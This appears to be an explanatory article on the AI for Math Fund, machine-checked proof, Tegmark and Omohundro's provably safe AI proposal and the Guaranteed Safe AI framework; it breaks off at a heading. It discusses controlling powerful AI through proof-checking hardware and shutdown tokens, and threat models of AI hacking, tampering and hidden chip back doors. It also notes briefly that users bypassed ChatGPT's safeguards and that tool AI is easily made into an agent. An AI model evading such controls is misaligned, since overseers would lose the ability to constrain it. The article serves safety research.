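# The AI for Math Fund and the case for provably safe AI

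## The AI for Math Fund and its link to AI safety

The AI for Math Fund is a philanthropic grant programme that pays for open tools, datasets and research to help artificial intelligence write and check mathematical proofs. XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, funds it, and Renaissance Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, runs it. The programme mainly serves mathematicians, but some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, want to use the same tools to let a powerful AI system act only where a machine-checked proof shows that it stays within stated limits.

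Their proposals rest on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the model allows. Testing a program on ten thousand inputs shows only how it behaves on those inputs, while a proof also covers the untested ones. But the proof applies only to a mathematical model of the program, so a fault the model leaves out, such as an overheating chip, can still cause a failure.

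### How machine-checked proof works

Formal verification starts from a specification, which states the requirement in a formal language so that a machine can check a proof against it. People write specifications and proofs in software called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle. The user states a theorem and supplies steps towards it, and the software shows what remains to be proved. A small program within it, called the trusted kernel, checks every step and is the part users have to trust. The search procedures around the kernel and any AI model that suggests steps may have bugs, but the kernel rejects bad steps from either. It therefore does not matter who or what wrote a proof, as long as the kernel accepts it and it adds no unproved assumptions.

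Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. If a proof has 20 steps and the author could make any of 10 moves at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, of which perhaps a handful work. The checker reads only one sequence. Real proofs offer far more than 10 moves at each step, and mathematicians rely on intuition to discard most of them. AI models can now do some of that discarding, and even if they are often wrong, it does little harm because the kernel catches their mistakes. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) points out that proof assistants also give automatic feedback, which developers can use to train the next model.

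Most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose, which a kernel cannot read. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical or technical text into a formal language. People who do this translation by hand sometimes find errors in the mathematics. In *Proof Positive*, Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, says that researchers at Imperial College London who were formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem found that a missing symbol invalidated an argument in a 1965 proof by Norbert Roby, on which later work had built. In September 2026, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) noted the news that Lean now had a formalization of the theorem.

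A kernel cannot tell whether a specification captures what its author wanted. Take a program that is supposed to sort a list of numbers. Its author writes the specification "the output is in order", meaning that for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output *y*, *y<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *y<sub>j</sub>*. Now consider a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions, so nothing in it can be out of order, and the program meets the specification for every possible input. In Lean the program and its proof are very short:

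```lean
def badSort (_xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (badSort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The second line of the theorem is the specification that each number must be no larger than any number after it. The last line is the proof, which uses the rule that an empty list always satisfies such a condition, so the theorem is true even though the program is useless.

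A specification for sorting must require that the output be in order and that every number occur in it exactly as often as in the input. Requiring only that the output be in order and as long as the input isn't enough, because a program that returns the right number of zeros would pass. Only a program that sorts can meet both requirements, though it could be extremely slow, since neither limits how long the program can take. A requirement such as "the AI does no serious harm" is much harder to write down, because people don't agree on what it means as they do on what a sorted list is.

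### Money and terms

XTX Markets and Renaissance Philanthropy launched the fund in December 2024 with $9.2 million. In *AI for Math Fund announcement*, a notice sent to a mailing list of type theorists, Constantin (2024) encouraged projects on AI methods for "proof assistants or other formal verification tools". Teams sent in 280 submissions, and XTX Markets then doubled its commitment to $18 million, UCLA reports. The Fields medallist Terence Tao, who sits on the fund's advisory board, attributed the doubling to the large number of good submissions. In September 2025 the fund announced 29 grants of up to $1 million each, averaging about $620,000.

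Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced a further $13.5 million in March 2026, bringing the total to $31.5 million. (The press release is dated March 5, 2025, evidently by mistake, since it lists an application deadline of March 30, 2026.) Of the new money, $10.5 million is for a second round of grants and $3 million is for micro-grants and other efforts to build the field. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, separately gave $10 million in 2025 to two related projects. One is the Mathlib Initiative, which pays professional reviewers to work on Mathlib, Lean's large library of computer-checked mathematics. The other is a new interface that combines Lean with natural language.

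Second-round grants range from $100,000 to $1 million for 12 to 24 months of work. Winners must make all code, datasets and research outputs open-access, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page. This condition matters for any use in safety because it lets people outside mathematics use the results. The page gives August 2026 as the decision date, but in early December it still linked only to the first 29 awards, and no list of 2026 winners appears to be public. The fund also offers seed grants of up to $100,000, which Technion's *Renaissance Foundation* notice lists as open until the end of 2026.

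### What the 2025 grants could do for safety

Most of the grants serve mathematicians. MIT News reports that one team is connecting Mathlib to a database of number theory objects. Researchers at UCLA and Princeton are working on automated proof search, with Sidorenko's conjecture, an open problem in combinatorics, as a test case. Other winners are building a Lean tutor and a game that teaches Lean. Lean dominates the portfolio. In *AI for Math fund projects*, Morrison (2025) counted 17 grants whose abstracts mention it and expected a few more to use it.

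The grant closest to software checking went to Pedro Ribeiro and Frank Soboczenski at the University of York. They study reactive programs, which keep running and respond to events around them, as a robot's controller does. One can describe such a program by the sequences of events it can produce. A program *P* refines a specification *S* when *S* permits everything *P* can do:

behaviours(*P*) ⊆ behaviours(*S*)

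Suppose *S* permits a robot arm to move only while a guard door is shut. A proof that the controller refines *S* rules out every run, however long, in which the arm moves with the door open. A refinement law is a theorem that establishes refinement for a whole class of programs. One very simple law is that a program that always does *P* refines one that may do either *P* or *Q*, because removing an option adds no new behaviour. Engineers can use such laws to turn an abstract design into a working program piece by piece, without reproving everything after each change.

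Engineers can also check refinement by exhaustive search, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of components. A system of 30 components with two states each has more than a billion joint states. The York team plans to fine-tune a language model to help, then combine it with existing refinement checkers. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Large Language Models For Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs* describes the training dataset, which will contain refinement propositions with both proofs and counterexamples. According to the team's conference abstract, *Large Language Models for Verification of Reactive Programs* (2026), good training data did not exist, so the researchers were still producing their own and had not yet done the evaluation.

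In the University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025), Ribeiro says he wants to automate proofs "at the core of checking that software behaves as intended", and mentions safe robotic systems as a possible result. He considers disproofs equally useful because they expose design mistakes before the public encounters them. The project aims at safety in the ordinary engineering sense. It uses a neural network to find proofs about programs, not about neural networks. It also shares the sorting program's problem, because a controller that never moves the arm would satisfy the rule about the door. The £114,000 grant is less than 1 per cent of the 2025 round.

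GNN-SMT, a Stanford project led by Clark Barrett, is less directly useful to software checkers. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. To prove a claim, one gives the solver the claim's negation. Any solution would be a counterexample, so if the solver establishes that there is none, the claim holds. Checking software produces many small claims of this kind, such as that an index never runs past the end of an array. In Carnegie Mellon University's *From Proof to Program*, the computer scientist Marijn Heule describes automated systems as strongest where a proof involves checking millions of cases, and interactive ones like Lean as strongest where it needs insight. GNN-SMT would combine the two by letting Lean users call a solver from inside a proof. Renaissance Philanthropy's *GNN-SMT* page describes a second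 component, an agent whose method of searching for proofs is inspired by working mathematicians. The page does not mention software checking as a goal, though Barrett's biography there credits him with pioneering formal methods for AI systems and lists him as co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

A much larger grant, of about $1 million according to the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*, funds AI assistants for Isabelle. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Copilots for Isabelle* notes that Isabelle has been used for landmark verification results in mathematics and computer science. For example, researchers used it to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A better assistant would help anyone who verifies software in Isabelle, so this grant may do more for software verification than York's, even though its stated subject is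 theorem proving in general.

Several grants build tools for autoformalization. At EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, the number theorist Maryna Viazovska and two computer scientists are developing software to translate whole research papers into Lean, according to EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025). Renaissance Philanthropy's *Document-Level Autoformalization* notes that one of the two, Viktor Kunčak, leads the group that built the software verifier Stainless. At Imperial, Kevin Buzzard's team is formalizing the statements of hundreds of recent research theorems. Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* presents the collection as a way to enlarge the vocabulary of theorem provers and as a set of hard exercises for AI systems.

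These projects would help with safety only if skill at translating mathematics carries over to translating requirements for software or machines. That is uncertain, because a theorem already has an exact meaning for the translator to preserve, while someone must first decide exactly what a requirement such as "the robot must not endanger bystanders" means.

Even when a statement's meaning is exact, its translation into Lean can have valid syntax and still be wrong, as the faulty specification of the sorting program was. Valid syntax is the easier part of the problem, but in 2025 even the best models had only modest success at writing Lean statements that had it. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Constraining LLMs for Theorem Proving* describes the work of another Imperial team, which is therefore designing components that produce correct Lean code by construction. The MathBench grant deals with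 the harder part, which is preserving the meaning. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* gives a student on that project the job of building datasets and models to measure how accurately AI systems translate informal statements into formal ones. Of all the general-purpose grants, MathBench addresses the problem that would most trouble a safety engineer, who has to know whether the formal requirement is the intended one.

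### The fund's stated purpose

Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* aims "to advance the pace and impact of math discovery", according to its list of winners. The fund looks for projects that could move the whole field forward and that no single university or company has reason to pay for. Its notice to summer fellows also lists formal verification among the areas it supports.

Speaking for the fund at its launch, Kalil said AI and mathematics could together advance fundamental mathematics, the reasoning capability of AI systems and "the synthesis of verifiable ...". In Jasutan's article he speaks of stronger hardware and software security. He also predicts "foolproof, hack-proof code", better checks on encryption, and safer self-driving cars and aviation controls. "Foolproof" is an overstatement, since a proof covers only what the specification and the model include.

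These claims are all about making technology in general more reliable. The fund's overview, list of winners, 2026 press release and fellowship notice do not mention AI safety. The phrase appears in the biographies of some grantees, including Barrett and Sam Adam-Day, an AI safety researcher on the Imperial team that works on Lean syntax. The published descriptions may not include all of the grantees' aims. In the discussion that Morrison started, Leni Aniva of the GNN-SMT team said that Renaissance Philanthropy seemed to have changed the text of the team's proposal before publishing it. Still, on the public record it is other people who connect the fund with AI safety, including supporters of provably safe AI and of related work with funding from the British research agency ARIA. Provably safe AI is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that powerful AI and its hardware run only what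 is proved to meet safety rules.

### The dispute over advancing AI for mathematics

When the AI for Math Fund's launch announcement appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, one commenter doubted that anyone should want to advance AI for mathematics. A defender replied that such progress is critical for guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to seek a quantitative safety guarantee. The defender granted that every advance in AI capabilities makes control harder, but thought this one was better than most and asked how it would do harm.

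The first of the critics' two answers was that AI with more mathematical skill might speed up automated machine learning research, and so bring forward an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. The defender found this plausible but thought programming skill would contribute more, and was unsure whether systems built on language models could set off such an explosion at all.

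The second answer was that guaranteed safe AI is so speculative that it should hardly count in the fund's favour, which leaves a prize that draws mathematically gifted people into work on AI capabilities and probably attracts those who think least about the risks. The commenter also doubted that the fund mattered much either way, because Google DeepMind would probably finish the work soon. The defender replied that engineers already use closely related methods to provide assurance, and challenged the critics to name a less speculative plan for AI far more capable than people. In a summary the defender admitted was uncharitable, the alternatives amounted to hoping that AI would solve the problem itself, or that AI overseers would somehow be easier to align than the systems they oversee.

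The two sides moved closer near the end. A critic conceded that guaranteed safe AI might be worth pursuing, but wanted researchers to design the guarantees first and add AI capabilities once those capabilities arrived on their own. The defender replied that this had been the plan all along, but that it required some advances in capability.

The critics are right that the fund promotes capabilities. Kalil lists better reasoning in AI systems among its benefits, and several grants fund work that produces data for training models. But the critics also predict that DeepMind would soon do the same work anyway, which weakens their worry about acceleration, since the fund would then change little. The defenders have a related problem, because if the fund pays for work that would not otherwise happen, it adds to capabilities as well as to safety.

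Events since then have supported the critic who wanted to design the guarantees first. In September 2026, the news about Fermat's Last Theorem led Baker to put off a post on how AI is changing mathematical research. The next week, before he had written it, news broke of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Grants of this size probably account for little of that pace. AI has become good at mathematics quickly, so the safety case for funding more of this ability is weaker than it was in 2024. The case for open tools that safety researchers can use has held up better.

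How formal proofs would make AI safer still has to be shown. Rajarshi, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, asked for comments on the Effective Altruism Forum about a plan to train people to write formal proofs as data for AI, and presented it as a contribution to AI safety. A reader replied that it was unclear why more contributions to Mathlib would make AI safer. The reader wrote that the plan seemed to address the risk that AI is stupid, and that clever AI is the greater danger to humanity. The reader also asked what one would do with a mathematical AI that could already produce Lean proofs.

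## Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for provably safe systems

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want to use machine-checked proof to control AI that may be more capable than people. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will hack computers as well as the best human hackers, and that some people will misuse it. Training a model to behave well gives little protection, because anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it. They therefore want limits that hold whatever the AI is trying to do. Proof can provide such limits because even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false statement.

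### From learned algorithm to locked hardware

The plan has three steps. First, AI discovers a useful algorithm, typically by training a neural network. It then rewrites the algorithm as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Finally, computers check the proof and run only code whose proof is valid.

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for fairly simple guarantees such as type safety, which rules out errors like using text as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to much richer properties, because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to write. They expect little loss of speed, since an operating system could keep a record of the programs it had already checked.

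The last step needs provably compliant hardware, which provably meets a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that will not run code without a proof. Such a device is governed by a provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks a requested action against a formal specification before the device acts. On a GPU, the contract would receive a program and a proof, then check that the proof is valid and that it establishes the required property of that exact program. If either check failed, the GPU would not start. Provable meta-contracts would set the rules for changing other contracts, for instance by a vote.

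Some contracts would not need to examine what the AI does. A GPU might run only while it received digital tokens that soon expire, so a regulator could shut it down by withholding them. That rule is easy to specify but hard to enforce against someone who can open the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys, but they list a rigorous theory of provably compliant hardware among the problems still to solve. They also want a global standard requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks.

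### Who writes the specification

Producing proof-carrying code involves four tasks: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out, and have AI do the other three tasks. People would have to understand only the specification and the program that checks the proof, so nobody would have to read the code or the proof itself, which might be enormous. A checker can be short. The one for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

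Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to know how to formalize "Don't harm humans". They would begin with cybersecurity, where they think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But that specification would still allow a thief to log in with a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential.

Recent experiments give good reason not to leave specifications to AI alone. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents wrote the specification, the code and the proof. On two sets of tasks, 11 and 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the verifier and the tests were sound, those specifications did not fully capture the tasks. The researchers also reproduced another group's method, under which the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of programs on a set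 of simple tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 per cent had no stated requirement on their output, so the verifier had shown little more than that they would finish running.

Human reviewers miss flaws in specifications too. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) had experts review specifications for about 1,000 programming problems, then tested the specifications against deliberately wrong answers and found that 60 were too weak. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent, but its specification accepted −9 and −8. Anyone who follows Tegmark and Omohundro's advice will have to test specifications even after humans approve them.

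### Why the deployed systems would not be neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They consider the inner workings of a language model too messy to verify, and they argue that a network's advantage lies in learning. During training, a computer can calculate how a small change to each of the network's weights (its numerical parameters) would affect its errors, then adjust all the weights at once. There is no such guidance when searching through ordinary programs. Once trained, the network is just one way of carrying out a computation, and they expect conventional code to do the same job as efficiently.

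The algorithm still has to be extracted from the network. A language model might write out the algorithm itself, much as a physicist can write an equation for a ball's flight without knowing how her brain predicts it. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this might require AGI, in which case it could come too late. Their alternative is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A second AI would inspect the first's weights and activity and recover the algorithm as code. As a test, they suggest training a network to sort lists and then working out its sorting method from the network alone.

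Sorting has a short, exact algorithm, but nobody knows whether face recognition has one. If a network's skill consists of millions of small regularities, code that reproduces it might be as large and as hard to verify as the network. The expectation that verified code would perform as well as the network depends on that code being easier to verify than the network.

### Proof as a search problem

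The plan uses AI for mathematics mainly in the last of its four tasks, which is to prove that the code is correct. Tegmark and Omohundro treat this as a search problem because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. AI had already mastered other search problems of this kind, such as chess and Go.

They also point out that splitting a proof into subgoals can make the search exponentially smaller. Suppose a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each. A search through the whole proof may have to try 2<sup>40</sup> sequences, about 1.1 trillion. If someone guesses the right halfway statement, two searches of 20 steps are enough:

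2<sup>20</sup> + 2<sup>20</sup> = 2,097,152

That is about 2 million sequences, or roughly 500,000 times fewer. With three correct intermediate statements, the total falls to 4 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 4,096.

The saving depends on finding intermediate statements that are true and divide the difficulty. Li, Shui and colleagues (2026), in *Maestro*, measured how much this matters on 100 hard algebra problems. An ordinary coding agent running the model Claude Fable 5 proved 77. A system that split difficult goals into subgoals, but could not revise a bad plan, proved 76. Adding a coordinating agent that could see the whole proof and change the plan raised the total to 91. In one proof, the coordinator discarded 22 intermediate statements, 19 of them already proved, because they all depended on a badly chosen curve.

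The first two challenge problems in the 2023 paper are to fully automate formal verification and to build a large database of correct programs with specifications and proofs. The AI for Math Fund's grants for proof tools support work on the first. Progress on the second has been slower, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) still described code verification benchmarks as often small and far fewer than those for mathematics. Tegmark has worked on the second problem, co-authoring DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, and a much larger collection in 2025.

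### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that their proposal is the only path to guaranteed control of AGI. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which concerns first-order logic, the standard logic for formalizing mathematics. By the theorem, if a statement *φ* is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms *T*, then *φ* has a proof from *T*. So if *φ* has no proof from *T*, some structure satisfies *T* and makes *φ* false.

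For a finite system that the axioms describe completely, the argument works, and it hardly needs Gödel. One could in principle list every state the system can reach from its starting state. If no state on the list is dangerous, the list itself proves safety. If one is, the steps that lead to it are a violation. (Finiteness matters here. For statements about all whole numbers, Gödel's incompleteness theorem allows truths that the axioms cannot prove.)

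The theorem shows much less when the axioms leave something out. Suppose the robot arm, which may move only while its guard door is shut, has a controller that relies on a door sensor. If the axioms don't include the assumption that the sensor is accurate, there is no proof that the arm stays still while the door is open. The theorem then guarantees only that there is a possible world, consistent with the axioms, in which the sensor is wrong, even though the sensor in the factory may work perfectly.

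The opposite error is more dangerous, because a system can have a valid proof and still fail. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a chip with a hidden capacitor that opens a back door after a rare instruction has gradually charged it. If the formal description of the chip covers only its digital states, it leaves out the capacitor, so a valid proof that no back door exists may not hold for the chip itself. They acknowledge this gap and ask for research to bound the errors that come from treating a physical device as a computation.

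The theorem also sets no useful limit on how long a proof may be. One kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, about 10<sup>2466</sup>, so nobody can list them. A short proof needs an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For example, a 64-bit counter that starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 2, returning to 0 when it runs out of room, passes through 2<sup>63</sup> values. We can prove that it never shows an odd number without checking each value, because zero is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Many real programs have helpful invariants, but someone has to find them, and some safe systems may have no short proof.

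A missing proof may mean that the system is unsafe, that the axioms are incomplete, or that nobody has searched hard enough for one. Omohundro has since defended a more cautious version of the claim, that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. The long record of security flaws in ordinary software makes that plausible, but the completeness theorem does not prove it.

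### How the forecast for mathematics turned out

In 2023 the best AI system could prove about 83 per cent of the theorems in Metamath's collection, but Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI could yet verify code unaided at the level they needed. They were hopeful that one soon would, and rejected the idea that this must take decades.

Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism was justified for mathematics. PutnamBench is a set of formal problems from an undergraduate competition, and in August 2025 a leading system solved just over half of them. By October 2026, Li and colleagues had reported solving 669 of the 672 problems. An ordinary coding agent running Claude Opus 5 solved 667 without Li and colleagues' coordinator.

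AI also proves new results. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). OpenAI released proofs for 719 research-level problems that month. AI still fails to prove some research theorems. Without web access, the best runs by Li and colleagues proved 34 of 48 theorems from recent papers.

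Mathematicians have begun to divide work with AI roughly as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed for software. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the constructions and proofs and wrote the Lean version. The human author chose the questions and checked the main Lean definitions and statements, which correspond to a program's specification.

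### How the forecast for software turned out

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, assembled 12,504 formal specifications for software and asked models to write code together with a proof that it met them. The tasks used Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proving to an automatic solver, while Lean requires a justification for every step. Together, the models solved far more tasks in Dafny than in Lean, probably because developers had trained them to use Lean for mathematics rather than code.

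In 2026 researchers tried other versions of the task. Li and colleagues tested agents on Verina and AlgoVeri, two sets of short programming tasks with fixed specifications. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues supplied both the specifications and the code and asked only for proofs. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues created a new test, AEGIS, from Rust programs they translated mechanically into Lean. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues gave agents 90 minutes to write and verify whole repositories, the multi-file projects that make up real software.

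| Test | Given | AI must write | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding (Bursuc and colleagues, Sept 2025) | Specification | Code, proof | Dafny / Verus / Lean | 82% / 44% / 27% |
| VeriContest, full task (Xie and colleagues, May 2026) | English description | Specification, code, proof | Rust with Verus | 6.76% |
| Vero (Ye and colleagues, Aug 2026) | Specifications for a repository | Code, proof | Lean | 27 of 43 repositories |
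| Verina (Li and colleagues, Oct 2026) | Specification | Code, proof | Lean | 189 of 189 |
| AlgoVeri (Li and colleagues, Oct 2026) | Specification | Code, proof | Lean | 76 of 77 |
| VeriContest, proofs only (Serbanuta and colleagues, Oct 2026) | Specification, code | Proof | Rust, translated into Lean | 1,325 of 1,325 theorems |
| AEGIS (Ganguly and colleagues, Oct 2026) | Specification, code | Proof | Rust, translated into Lean | 1,054 of 2,000 statements |

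Current AI can solve almost any short task when given the specification. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on the Verina tasks in Lean, and together the models solved only a quarter of them, with five attempts each. A year later, four ordinary coding agents each solved all of the tasks. Part of the improvement came from better models, and part came from letting the agents run Lean repeatedly and learn from its error messages. Serbanuta and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to prove the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs in Verus. It succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts.

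Proofs have also become cheap. The 1,325 Lean proofs cost $1,792 in total and took about 35 hours. Trying to prove a program correct can reveal faults that tests miss. In one AlgoVeri task, two models wrote a textbook algorithm that passed every test. Only the failed attempt to prove it correct led to an input on which it broke the specification.

Mathematical skill carries over less well to the details of real machines. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of another Lean benchmark, warned that success in formal mathematics need not extend to verified code. Ganguly and colleagues tested one system on both, and it proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems but only 52.7 per cent of the AEGIS statements, with 30 minutes for each. In ordinary arithmetic *x* + 1 is always larger than *x*, but an unsigned 32-bit number in Rust cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, so a proof about the program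 must show that it never adds 1 to that value. Loops, conversions between number types and changes to stored data add similar obligations. Some of the unproved AEGIS statements may be false, since an AI agent wrote them.

Large projects are also difficult because separate proofs can depend on the same few invariants. The best agent that Ye and colleagues tested met 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The remaining proofs often needed invariants that the agent had not found, so more attempts at the separate proofs would not have helped. Newer models have since overtaken those that Ye and colleagues tested, and some agents ran out of time while still writing proofs.

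The lowest score in the table is for the task that also requires the AI to write the specification. In May, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51 per cent of the VeriContest problems but correct specifications for only 57.16 per cent. Vempaty and colleagues reached 7.79 per cent on part of the full task in November, using the older model Claude Opus 4.7. Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast about proving has therefore largely come true for short programs and partly for large ones. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their results will carry over to their customers' software, for which someone must write the specifications from scratch.

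### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing Python programs, accepts formal verification as one safety method among several but thinks its supporters claim too much. He argues that even a small model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also argues that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant, because the rounding can itself cause faults.

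Omohundro agrees that verifying the weights of today's language models is probably impractical. He would leave the network unverified and check what it proposes to do. The 2023 paper also proposes requiring even inscrutable systems to supply a safety proof for each recommended action. Checking actions answers the objection about weights, but it makes the specification harder to write. Unlike a proof about a sorting program, a proof that a robot's next movement is safe has to account for where people are standing.

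Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He would use verified software wherever it performs better, but expects that some tasks will still need learned systems, whose risks people must manage in another way. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer in 2023 was that networks lose their advantage once training is over. Omohundro now says that nobody needs to eliminate machine learning, which concedes much of the point. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that verification can make even conventional code less efficient. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify.

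Hatfield-Dodds's last objection concerns "tool AI", which would solve problems for people without acting on goals of its own. He thinks this restriction would not last, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, requesting the answer as commands for a robot, and running the whole exchange in a loop.

Omohundro accepts that the conversion is easy and uses this to argue for building checks into the infrastructure. Governments could regulate powerful AI more easily if it needed vast data centres, but he concedes that models small enough for a phone may be able to do harm. The checks would then have to protect whatever an AI might attack. The 2023 paper puts nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, ahead of GPUs. A laboratory whose equipment required a proof for every action would have some protection even from an AI on an unregulated phone,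 if nobody could tamper with the equipment. Better theorem provers do not remove the need for tamper-proof equipment, because someone must first describe how an attacker could interfere with a physical machine.

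## The "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" framework and its critics

A proof about a laboratory machine depends on a description of the machine and its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls this description the world model and makes it one of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote the paper with 15 other researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Clark Barrett, who leads the AI for Math Fund's GNN-SMT project, is also a co-author.

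"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Good test results also apply only to conditions similar to those tested. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that may change once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

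### What the guarantee consists of

The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, by proof or by a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A typical guarantee has the form

P<sub>*M*</sub>(the AI violates the specification) ≤ *δ*, for every world model *M* under consideration

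where *δ* is the largest acceptable risk. A formal proof that no violation can occur gives *δ* = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable risk, ideally through public deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

Without a world model, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, they can verify that a robot arm moves only while its sensor reports a shut door. To verify an outcome, such as the arm never hitting anyone, they need a world model that covers how the sensor can fail, how quickly the arm stops and where people can go.

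Nobody can predict exactly where people will go, but the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must establish safety for each of them. Suppose the model lets people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the arm takes half a second to stop. The arm must start braking while everyone is still more than a metre from any point it could reach before it stops. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen along with things that never will. The model in this example would be unsound if someone ran at 5 metres per second.

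Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an understandable world model may be easier to build than an understandable AI. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They do not settle how often this holds outside games.

### The three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. These are the levels that matter most:

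| Component | Level | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| | 3 | Probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| | 4 | Simplified models that provably agree with the laws of physics |
| | 5 | No world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
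| | 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| | 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| | 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 2 | A standard set of tests |
| | 7 | A search for failures that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| | 8 | The same search, with a known limit on what it has missed after a finite time |
| | 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can bring to zero |
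| | 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee requires a verifier of Level 8 or above. At Level 7, engineers who stop the search after a week do not know how much it has missed. At Level 8, they might know that it has covered 99 per cent of the possible states. An attacker can still look for a failure in the other 1 per cent, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect attacks from people and other AI systems. Level 9 is therefore a more sensible threshold for a system with determined enemies. Level 10 adds little when the guarantee is a formal proof, since a small trusted program can check a proof that nobody could read.

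A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a flawless Level 9 proof about a Level 1 simulator establishes only what happens in the simulator.

### An easy application and two hard ones

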